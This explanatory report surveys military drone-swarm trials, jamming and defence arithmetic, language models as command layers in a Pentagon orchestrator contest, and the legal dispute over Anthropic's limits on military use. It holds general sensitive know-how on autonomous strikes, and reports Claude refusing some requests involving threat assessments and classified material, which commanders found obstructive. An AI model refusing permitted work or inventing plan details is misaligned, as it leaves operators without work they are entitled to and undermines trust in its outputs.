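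William Roper, who led the office behind the test, said the swarm had no leader and that every drone communicated with every other. For 103 drones, that would be 5,253 pairs, so the drones may have relayed some messages. The announcement doesn't include the number of drones that failed or any measure of how well the group carried out a task. It is good evidence that the drones survived launch and flew together, but weaker evidence that they could complete a mission.

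DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started the OFFSET programme in 2017 to test swarms of air and ground robots in mock towns. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) reports that the last experiment, at Fort Campbell, used more than 300 platforms. They came from two separate systems, made by Raytheon and Northrop Grumman, and included backpack-sized ground vehicles. Raytheon's team had planned for at least 250 vehicles but had 183, of which 139 could fly, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). That study used a simulator to work out how to launch so many vehicles from a small area.

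One operator controlled 130 physical and 30 simulated drones with Raytheon's system, according to C4ISRNet's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment*. But counting only the operator leaves out most of the people involved. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) lists five roles in one OFFSET team: a commander, a swarm operator, an engineer who monitored the drones' condition, an officer in charge of launch, recovery and safety, and field support staff. A swarm may still save labour overall, but the number of operators doesn't measure how much.

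### Trials since 2025

On 28 April 2026, eight quadcopters flew as a group near Usk in Wales in a demonstration for the British Ministry of Defence. Each drone had its own human pilot. Applied Intuition UK, which led the work, told Janes that this was a safety requirement for the day (*Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass*, 2026). The company also said there should be no limit to the number of drones in a swarm. A flight of eight cannot establish this, because radio traffic, collision risk and launch space all become harder to manage as the group grows.

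A British minister said in a statement quoted by Forces News that the project's first phase finished that month. The Army has since spent eight weeks experimenting with a test bed of eight drones. Dstl calls the experiment successful but gives no figures for completed tasks, detection errors or lost drones.

Soldiers from Australia, Britain and the United States flew up to six drones at a time on Salisbury Plain in 2026, up from two in earlier exercises. The trial was part of AUKUS, the three countries' security partnership. Operators assigned an area, and the software divided it, scanned it and sent back images. It rained almost continuously, and one operator called the software "pretty simple" (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). *Strength in swarms* (British Army, 2026) reports that two of the three weeks went on preparation and only one on missions. The main advance was in data sharing.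 A British drone's findings went to a British server, which passed them to American and Australian servers. Allies can therefore use one another's data, but the exchange between countries depends on links to the ground.

Armed trials have been smaller still. In January 2026, a single operator at a Florida range sent three armed drones against three separate targets at once, according to the software maker Auterion (*Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, Inside Unmanned Systems, 2026). American officials called it the first armed swarm attack on simulated targets (DefenseScoop, 2026). One target was an inflatable tank. A month earlier in Munich, Auterion had shown ten drones from three manufacturers working together, two for surveillance and eight for attack, according to Janes.

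Claimed swarm sizes often far exceed what has been demonstrated. Sweden's defence minister said in January 2025 that one soldier would be able to control up to 100 drones with a Saab system (Jennings, *Sweden to field fast-tracked 'swarming drone' capability, says defence minister*). The demonstration video showed ten (Gosselin-Malo, 2025, *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*). In a Norwegian design described by Janes, an operator flies one surveillance drone and attack drones follow it automatically. This design needs simpler software and is easier to build, but the whole group depends on the lead drone unless another can take its place.

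Chinese demonstrations are harder to judge. A state-owned electronics company flew 119 fixed-wing drones together in 2017, more than Perdix, but film of a formation cannot show whether the drones were coordinating or following a script. The 2,000 drones over Zhuhai are evidence of manufacturing capacity and reliable control, but not of a military swarm. Airshow China, scheduled for 7 to 13 December 2026, has a separate zone for unmanned equipment, according to Global Times' *16th Airshow China holds full-scale rehearsal with J-20A, J-35A in spotlight* (2026). Because exhibitions are designed to impress, it may not show how well the drones coordinate.

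### Group control at the front in Ukraine

The clearest official account of coordinated drones in combat conditions is the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), which describes cargo drones. An operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without GPS. The operator switches between them with a click and flies each by hand only in the last minutes.

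The Da Vinci Wolves battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month of using the system, according to the ministry's statement in UNN's *Group control of drones has allowed the delivery of supplies* (2026). The statement omits the number of deliveries and whether the battalion also received more drones. The saving in labour is still plausible. If a flight takes 20 minutes and needs an operator for only the last 3, one person could in principle handle six drones in turn, provided they arrive at different times.

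This may not be a swarm by the strict definition. The software plans the routes and prevents collisions, but the ministry doesn't claim that the drones divide the work among themselves or take over the work of a lost drone.

### The Swedish test of January 2026

In January 2026, a drone in Sweden searched an area, ranked the vehicles it found and dropped an explosive on the one it ranked highest. The Swedish company Scaleout supplied the software, and the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors supplied the drone. A small image-recognition model ran on board. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (2026).

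People set the mission's limits beforehand and chose the kind of target, an armoured engineering vehicle. They also drew the map that the drone relied on, according to Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026). Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains that the company's software ranks targets by criteria that users set for each mission. A person pressed the button to start, and a pilot stood by to take over.

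The software recognised the vehicles, estimated their positions, applied the ranking and flew to the target. It chose the target only by applying people's criteria to what the camera saw, but no person had to approve the strike on that particular vehicle. That comes close to the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, one that selects and engages targets without further human action once activated.

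Tom's Hardware reports that the drone completed the mission without needing communication. It doesn't mention any jamming during the flight, and only a test with jamming would show how well the drone copes with it. Scaleout describes a flight without a network connection at −18°C in heavy fog, which Tom's Hardware treats as a separate test. In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, Scaleout's chief executive later gave the same temperature for the demonstration with BAE Systems Bofors, so the two flights may belong to the same event.

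Scaleout says its position estimates came within 1 to 2 metres of the target, but it doesn't report how often the model misclassified vehicles. That error rate matters most where real targets are rare, as in the example of the missile launcher among 10,000 vehicles. The test used only one drone, and Scaleout says the next step is for drones to divide up search areas and hand targets to one another.

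### Jamming

A swarm may depend on three kinds of radio signal: satellite navigation, the link to its operator and the links between drones. A jammer drowns them in noise. Without obstacles, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so the strength of a wanted signal relative to the jamming is:

signal / jamming = (P₁ / P₂) × (d₂ / d₁)²

Here P₁ and d₁ are the power and distance of the wanted transmitter, and P₂ and d₂ are those of the jammer. Suppose a 1,000-watt jammer is 5 kilometres from the swarm and uses the same frequency and similar antennas. If the operator is also 5 kilometres away and transmits at 10 watts, the jamming is 100 times as strong as the operator's signal. A neighbouring drone 50 metres away needs only 0.1 watts for its signal to be as strong as the jamming. Short links between neighbours can therefore keep working when the link to the operator fails. But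 if the swarm flies to within 500 metres of the jammer, the jamming becomes 100 times as strong as the neighbour's signal too.

Flying without GPS removes one weakness that electronic warfare can exploit, and encryption prevents an opponent from reading or forging a drone's messages, but noise can still drown those messages out. The Ukrainian ministry nonetheless writes that flying without GPS makes its drones invulnerable to electronic warfare, and it credits secure communications with keeping them on course.

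Designers can instead plan for losing contact. Scaleout's software stores what a drone has detected and sends it when a link returns. In a later test by the company, a ground computer that had lost its connection kept analysing images and then sent its backlog in order of priority. This preserves information, but two separated groups can still claim the same task.

### Batteries, shared faults and cost

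A quadcopter that uses 100 watts to hover can fly for 30 minutes on a 50-watt-hour battery. An onboard computer that draws 15 watts cuts this to 26 minutes, and one that draws 50 watts cuts it to 20. Scaleout's chief executive lists power, heat and weight among the hardest constraints.

Because flights are short, a force also needs many more drones than it has in the air. If each drone flies for 26 minutes and then charges for an hour, keeping 10 in the air takes about 33, even if none is lost and travel to and from the area takes no time. At OFFSET's last experiment, one company showed carriers that could automatically launch, recover and charge up to 80 drones.

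A swarm can survive the loss of single drones, but identical software can make all of them fail together. If each of ten drones has an independent 10 per cent chance of failure, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion. If a software fault that would disable every drone has a 1 per cent chance of appearing, that chance is at least 1 per cent. Operators can improve a whole swarm quickly by sending it a better image-recognition model, but a faulty model spreads just as fast. They can reduce this risk by updating a few drones first, though the swarm then runs mixed versions for a while.

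Whether coordination is worth having depends on its cost. Ukraine says it stopped 7,225 of the 7,947 Molniya and Lancet drones. If that count is right, about 9 per cent got through. If the radios, sensors and computers for a swarm tripled the price of each drone, coordination would have to raise that share to 27 per cent to break even.

Simpler improvements compete with coordination for the same money. UA.News' *Russia attacked Ukraine with 96 drones, including 64 jet-powered ones* (2026) reports that Russia launched the 96 drones, including decoys, on the night of 24 November. By its preliminary count, Ukraine stopped 45 of the 64 jet-powered drones (70 per cent) and 28 of the 32 others (88 per cent). The numbers are small, but they suggest that extra speed may have helped drones get through without any swarm software.

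### Defences against swarms

Drones can overwhelm a defence by arriving together. Suppose a laser needs 5 seconds for each drone and can reach 1,000 metres. Drones flying at 20 metres per second cross that distance in 50 seconds, so if 50 arrive at once, the laser can stop only 10. If the same 50 arrive 5 seconds apart, it can stop them all. Drones need only a shared timetable to arrive together, but a swarm can also reassign the targets of drones that have been destroyed.

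Microwave weapons can hit several drones at once because their beam is wider than a laser's. Their radio waves disrupt or damage the electronics inside the drones, so flying without a radio link offers no protection. Centrum.cz, citing the British defence ministry, reports that a British demonstrator disabled more than 100 drones across all its trials and defeated two swarms in a single engagement. The wide beam can also harm friendly electronics, which limits where troops can use it.

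Interceptor drones can stop attackers one by one, but a person or software has to match each interceptor with a target. Matching them is the same problem as dividing the search areas, with more drones and far less time, so defenders can use swarm software too. Lockheed Martin tested a defensive swarm called CARI in an American exercise in September 2026. The drones form a barrier and adjust it as the attacking swarm changes course. According to the company's account in Mediafax, the formation held even when some drones temporarily lost connection.

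## Language models as the command layer for swarms

A swarm can divide an area among its drones and reassign the work when one drops out, but a person still has to tell it where to search and what to look for. Operators usually do this by drawing on a map or choosing from menus. With a language model, they can say or type the order. The model turns the order into a plan that other software can check, explains the plan to the operator and revises it as reports arrive. In January 2026, the Pentagon offered up to $100 million for orchestrator software that accepts orders this way. By November 2026, it had not published any results.

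### From a spoken order to a search

Suppose a commander with six quadcopters says at two o'clock: "Search between the river and the railway for the missing truck, north end first. Stay clear of the village and be back by half past two." An orchestrator could handle the order like this:

1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text.
2. The language model fills in a form. The goal is to find a truck, and the area is a rectangle on the map, 2 kilometres from north to south and 1.2 kilometres wide. The village is off limits, the north comes first and the deadline is 14:30.
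3. A conventional planning program splits the rectangle into six lanes, each 200 metres wide. Each drone's camera covers a strip 50 metres wide, so a drone has to fly about 8 kilometres to search its lane, sweeping from side to side as it moves south. At 10 metres per second, that takes about 13 minutes.
4. A separate program checks the plan against fixed limits. The drones can fly for 26 minutes but must land with a fifth of their battery left, which gives them just under 21 minutes. The search and 5 minutes of travel take just over 18, so the plan passes if the drones leave by 14:11. The program also checks that no route enters the village or comes too close to another drone's.
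5. The language model describes the plan in a few sentences beside a map of the routes. The commander approves or corrects it.
6. Each drone receives its lane and flies it using its own onboard software. It doesn't need the language model again unless the plan changes.

If one drone fails at launch, the other five have to split its lane among them. Each then needs 16 minutes to search and 5 to travel, slightly more than the battery rule allows. The planning program can detect the conflict but can't determine which part of the order matters least. The language model can explain the choice to the commander and turn a reply such as "skip the last bit in the south" into a revised plan.

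### Ambiguous words, invented details and lost links

"Stay clear of the village" could mean staying 100 metres away or 500. Either reading can produce a valid plan, so the check in step 4 won't reveal a misunderstanding. Even the Pentagon's sample order for uncrewed surface vessels (USVs), "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition*, 2026), can be misread. Where a compass points 10 degrees away from true north, compass east and true east lead to places about 870 metres apart.

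BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* gives a harder example, in which drones are ordered to hold position, save battery and wait for new tasks "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The order doesn't define a threat or specify what the drones should do if one crosses the line. If no standing order covers this, the orchestrator should request clarification rather than fill the gap itself, because the decision belongs to the commander.

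Invented details are harder to notice because they look like normal entries. If the search form needs an altitude and the commander never mentioned one, the model might enter a plausible 60 metres. It might also enter the village's coordinates from memory instead of looking them up, and if they were wrong, the checking program would protect the wrong place. Designers can require the model to take every entry from the commander's words, the map or a standing order, and to leave the rest blank for a person to fill in.

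The explanation in step 5 can also hide a mistake. If the model bases it on the original order, the explanation will describe what the commander wanted even when the routes do something else. The model has to base the explanation on the finished plan, and the map has to show the routes the drones will receive.

Small error rates also add up across an order. If the model gets each of six entries right 98 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, about one order in nine will contain a mistake before anyone checks it. The same order may also produce different plans each time it is given, as Johansson and Riihonen's experience with Copilot suggests.

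A lost link causes different problems depending on when it happens. If the model runs in a distant data centre, nobody can give a new order in plain language once that connection is lost. If the link fails while the plan awaits approval, the software has to treat silence as a refusal. Once the drones are flying, a revised order may reach only some of them. If one drone finds the truck and the commander calls the others back, two that don't receive the message will keep searching. Numbering each version of the plan lets drones that regain contact identify the newer one, and a preset rule can determine when a drone returns if it receives no messages.

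### The Pentagon's orchestrator challenge

The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, opened the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge on 13 January 2026. Its partners were the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of Special Operations Command. They wanted software that could turn voice, text or touch into instructions for many types of vehicle. Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, who led the warfare group, said in the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) that commanders should be able to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language. The form in the search example has the same four elements.

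Companies had until 25 January to apply. The $100 million is a cap on all the awards combined, and the organisers expected to make several. A company that fails one stage cannot enter the next, while successful companies can move directly to contracts for wider use.

The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes a six-month competition in five phases. The first phase involves only software, and later ones use real vehicles. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Pentagon's description of the later phases includes "target-related awareness and sharing" and, finally, "launch to termination". The competition therefore covers much more than converting speech into instructions.

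The latest official statement is from 19 November and appears in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). It says the programme has advanced and the department will publish the results when the challenge is complete. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload. The statement doesn't give the number of vehicles, the share of orders carried out correctly or the names of the remaining companies.

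The challenge has probably taken longer than planned, since six months from the application deadline would have ended in late July. A reorganisation may have contributed to the delay. In July, the Pentagon placed both the Defense Innovation Unit and the warfare group under a new office for unmanned systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. The prize is small compared with the more than $6 billion the department says it invested in unmanned systems over the past year.

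BGR writes that an operator can currently control only one drone, but one person controlled 130 physical drones in the OFFSET programme in 2021. The new challenge is harder in other ways, since it involves giving orders in ordinary language to air and sea vehicles from different makers.

### What each company offered

Neither the January announcement nor the November statement names a competitor. Most of what is known comes from Bloomberg, which relied on documents it had seen and unnamed sources.

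OpenAI did not submit its own bid. A spokesperson said that two of its existing partners had included its open-source model in their bids, and called the company's involvement "cursory". Two unnamed people told Bloomberg that the model would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and that it would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targets. Another unnamed source said that OpenAI would provide only the open-source model, not its most advanced ones, and might help with installation.

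One of the successful bids, dated 25 January, includes a graphic that seems to give OpenAI a broader role than translation. It assigns OpenAI "command-and-control" and places its software inside the orchestrator, between the operator and the machines, though a translation step would sit in the same place. The division of work among the companies is better evidence, because bid graphics are partly advertising. Applied Intuition, whose British arm later led the eight-drone demonstration in Wales, was in charge of the bid and would supply the interface. Sierra Nevada Corporation would integrate the parts, and Noda AI, rather than OpenAI, would provide the software that controls the drones.

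SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI entered together, according to Bloomberg. The Decoder says they were reportedly working on the whole project, unlike OpenAI. Their system's design and performance are not public, so it is unclear how much of the planning their language model would do.

Anthropic also submitted a proposal, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). At the time, it was negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Kim writes in *구글, 미 국방부 드론 기술 개발 경쟁 프로그램서 자진 철회* that the Pentagon did not select the proposal and that Anthropic reportedly considered it compatible with its chief executive's limits on autonomous weapons. A system that only interpreted orders could have met such limits, but the proposal is not public.

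Google was among the successful bidders but withdrew on 11 February, according to people briefed on the matter. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) says the decision followed an internal ethics review, citing records seen by its reporters. Google officially blamed a lack of resources, and a spokesperson said it wanted to focus on projects where its models were most effective. The records are good evidence that a review took place, but they don't prove that it caused the withdrawal, since Google could have had both ethical and practical reasons.

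### Anduril's jets and Scout AI's drone

On 10 September 2024, the arms maker Anduril showed reporters one person commanding four small jets in West Texas. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek*, an engineer used voice and keyboard commands to send them on patrol, beginning with "Mustang, fence in". Mustang was the group's call sign, and "fence in" is pilots' shorthand for preparing to enter a combat area. When a simulated enemy aircraft approached, the software prompted him for permission to intercept it, then again before firing a simulated missile.

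Short spoken commands were enough because planners had done much of the work before the flight. They could draw the patrol boundary, choose from ready-made formations and behaviours, and specify when the jets had to ask permission. A code phrase then started a behaviour already in the plan. Speech recognition and a list of known phrases could handle such commands, and neither eyewitness report mentions a language model. The demonstration is therefore evidence for voice control, but not for a language model's ability to plan.

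The flight was also easier than combat. There was no jamming, and Anduril simulated the advanced sensors that the jets lacked. Axios' *In remote Texas, Anduril probes future of drone warfare* (2024) says the routes were not planned, but Air & Space Forces Magazine could not tell how much Anduril had programmed beforehand. Anduril said it had made more than 200 live flights and run 40,000 simulations, but those totals don't include a failure rate.

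The Air Force has since moved towards buying such aircraft. Novelly (2026), in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*, reports that six other companies will compete to develop the autonomy software. Buying the software separately makes it easier to replace a poor planner, but the software and aircraft then need a common format for orders and reports.

The start-up Scout AI has given a language model a larger role. In a test in central California, the company entered a command into its Fury Orchestrator, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission. According to TechSpot, that model delegated tasks to smaller models, each with about 10 billion parameters, on a ground vehicle and a drone. The system found a target and destroyed it with an explosive drone.

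Once compressed, the larger model would take up about 50 gigabytes, which a computer at a command post could hold, and each smaller one about 5, which a well-equipped drone could carry. But one successful mission cannot show how often the system would misread an order or whether it could manage fifty vehicles.

### How much of the work needs a frontier model

Conventional software is better than a language model at dividing the work among drones. With 20 drones and 20 areas, there are about 2.4 × 10^18 ways to give each drone its own area. Bertsekas's bidding method finds an assignment within a known distance of the best one without trying them all. An assignment written by a language model has no such guarantee and usually takes longer to produce.

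A map can also be better than speech for giving the order. Ukrainian operators of cargo drone groups mark an area on a screen, which is more exact than describing where it begins and ends. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches high-stakes AI drone swarm challenge* questions whether voice input would speed up command or merely add another layer. The answer depends partly on how long the commander takes to check the plan. If a model takes 5 seconds to prepare a plan and the commander takes 20 to check it, a model twice as fast shortens the process by only a tenth.

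Language models are more useful for orders that a menu's designers did not foresee. A commander might tell the drones to hold off searching the lanes near a bridge until an ambulance has passed, then search them from the south. A language model can turn that order into conditions and a sequence of steps, which a conventional planner can use to calculate routes. It can also read a report that the bridge has closed and suggest a change to the plan.

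These tasks need a capable model, but not necessarily a frontier one. OpenAI's partners chose an open-source model for their bids, and Scout AI's planning model is far smaller than the trillion-parameter models described earlier. BGR reports that the challenge also requires systems to work with limited cloud access, which favours models that fit on local computers. A frontier model may still be better at handling long orders with several conditions, or at detecting unclear orders. To find out, evaluators would have to have the same operators run similar missions using a map and menus, then a local model, then a frontier model, and compare the time taken and the mistakes that reached the drones.

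Several people familiar with the contest, including defence officials, told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate orders and not control the drones' behaviour. That distinction is hard to maintain when orders are vague. If the model translates "clear of the village" as 100 metres instead of 500, its translation changes where the drones fly. Officials can narrow its discretion by limiting it to entries on the form, requiring it to prompt for anything missing and leaving the authority to launch with a person. But the commander then has to check the entries, which takes longer when an order covers more vehicles and conditions.

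## Limits on military use set by companies, courts and treaties

An AI company can refuse to sell its models for certain military uses, but a US appeals court ruled in September 2026 that the Pentagon may then shut that company out of defence work. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons does not ban any particular weapon, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November, governments gave themselves two more years to draft international rules but did not decide whether those rules will be binding.

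### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic began supplying Claude for American intelligence and defence work through Palantir in late 2024. In July 2025, it signed an agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million, as Wei and Shu recount in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026). That September, the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person's approval.

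Those limits left most military work open. In Maven, Claude could search reports and rank targets as long as a person decided on each strike. But the department had other complaints. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the Pentagon, the court record describes Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Such refusals may be a more immediate problem for a commander than either contract limit.

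On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. The label lets the department exclude a supplier that could expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage. Formal notices followed in early March. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their defence work.

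The department also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. American forces attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's order, with Claude still in Maven. Anthropic told the court that this contradicted the ban on contractors. A gradual replacement is hard to reconcile with the urgent grounds the department gave for the designation, though a department at war could reasonably prefer it to a sudden shutdown.

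### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns adversaries that might sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under that law and found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. She wrote that officials wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable reason to believe that it would sabotage its model. The quotation appears in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, which reposts an American news report.

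The second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is broader and covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Challenges to it go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation because it didn't want to manage how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

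Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the department considered authorised and necessary. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but they held that the legal question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). They read "manipulate" in the law as "arrange, operate, or control". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply chain risk under the law.

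Anthropic argues that under the majority's reading, the law could apply to every government contractor. The objection has some force, because almost any software company controls what its product will do, if only through licence terms. The department still has to show a risk to national security, which limits where the law applies, but courts usually defer to the military on that point.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because her case concerned a law that requires a bad motive. Both rulings therefore stand. The department may exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' defence work, but the appeals ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from buying it.

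On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts a rehearing, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three reversals are weak evidence for that prediction without a count of the rehearing requests the court turned down.

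Even if a court removes the label, the work might not come back, because the department would still be free to choose another supplier. Vincent reported that the department had moved all the Maven work to other models months before the September ruling and planned to move the last of its classified work by the end of that month.

### The case for each side

Voters can replace a president and Congress can cut off funds for a war, but neither has a say in who runs Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war must remain with officials accountable to the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical tool creates a risk even if it means no harm. This argument applies whether or not Anthropic's two limits are wise, because a government that accepts them has less ground to object if another supplier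 forbids the use of its product to defend a particular ally.

According to Wei and Shu, a supplier can influence military decisions without giving an order by building refusals into the model, changing the model's behaviour with an update, or threatening to withdraw it. The armed forces may also be unable to find out why a model refused. Wei and Shu propose that the state own the software that assigns tasks, keeps records and requires human approval, and treat each company's model as a replaceable part. A simple test of this arrangement is whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy overnight.

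The proposal is untested, but it shows a gap in the government's case. If the danger is dependence on one supplier, the department can buy from several without blacklisting any. The best reason for blacklisting a supplier is that contractors might otherwise build Claude into their own products, where a refusal could surprise a commander who didn't know the product used Claude.

Anthropic argues first that current frontier models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The models' poor results at locating objects in radar images support this.

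Its stronger argument is that "lawful" may permit far more than legislators had in mind. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past movements from a phone company. American agencies have bought similar location records from data brokers without a warrant. A shortage of analysts long limited what anyone could do with such records. Suppose an analyst needs one hour to combine a person's purchases, movements and posts into a profile. Profiling 270 million American adults would take 135,000 analysts working full-time for a year. If a model could do the same for 10 cents a person, it would cost $27 million. The hour and the 10 cents are both invented figures, but they show how a practical limit on surveillance can disappear without any change in the law.

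Autonomous weapons raise a similar problem, because the main American limits on them are in a policy the department can rewrite. A supplier that agrees to "all lawful uses" also agrees in advance to whatever the department later permits. Congress could settle both questions with laws, which would have more democratic authority than a company's contract. Until it does, a supplier's refusal is one of the few outside checks, and it works only while the supplier is hard to replace.

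### What other laboratories accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's order against Anthropic. The parts of the contract it published allow "all lawful purposes" but bar the model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That exception is narrower than Anthropic's, since it forbids nothing that those rules allow. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later relaxation wouldn't apply to its models. That would be a real difference from a plain promise to allow lawful uses, but confirming it would require the full contract, which isn't public.

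After criticism, OpenAI announced in early March that it had added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban doesn't cover unintentional collection, and surveillance aimed at foreigners also picks up Americans' messages. The company also limits use by running the models in data centres, keeping its own safeguards on them and assigning staff with security clearances to the work. This arrangement restricts autonomous weapons, because drones often have to act without a link to a data centre. It doesn't cover OpenAI's open-weight models, such as the one in the bids for the orchestrator challenge.

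xAI reportedly accepted "all lawful use" on classified systems in February, with no public exceptions. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance from its published principles in February 2025. The laboratories therefore differ less in whether they work with the armed forces than in whether they keep a limit that the government can't remove on its own.

That may become harder. In June 2026, Trump signed NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum on AI in national security. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

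### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, governs American autonomous weapons. The department issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. Under the directive, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks in Geneva, the US government said that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and that judgment doesn't require manual control of the weapon. A commander can exercise it beforehand by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use the weapon. For example, a commander who sends a drone to search 4 square kilometres of desert for an hour and attack only mobile missile launchers could satisfy the directive even if nobody sees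 the launcher before the drone strikes. The same order over a town might not, because the drone would encounter many more vehicles and civilians.

The directive requires the department's engineers to test a weapon under realistic conditions and its lawyers to review it. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as ship guns that shoot down incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. But the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to a comment Breaking Defense quoted when the 2023 version appeared.

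In a statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the department describes the directive differently, saying it maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is misleading if "in the loop" means approving each strike, because the directive sets conditions for building weapons that attack without such approval. The drone in the Swedish test would count as such a weapon, even though a pilot stood by to take over.

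NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed schedule for revision. The department appears not to have published a new version by late November, so the 2023 text is still the public one. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite, asking what would protect American and allied troops if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026).

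The Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own. That statement about current practice doesn't contradict the doctrine's description of a possible future.

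### The text of September 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its 128 member states have added protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, but none on autonomous weapons. An attacker using autonomous weapons must still follow the general laws of war, which require distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate harm to civilians and taking feasible precautions to protect them.

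On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of government experts adopted a final report by consensus after more than a decade of talks. It contains elements for a future instrument but leaves that instrument's legal form open, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), so the report itself is not binding.

The group had worked since 2024 on a shared draft. The 2025 version would ban autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war. For the rest, it called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", for example through limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of a weapon's operation. The United States has long preferred "judgment" to "control" because a commander can exercise judgment before a launch, while "control" suggests some power over the weapon afterwards.

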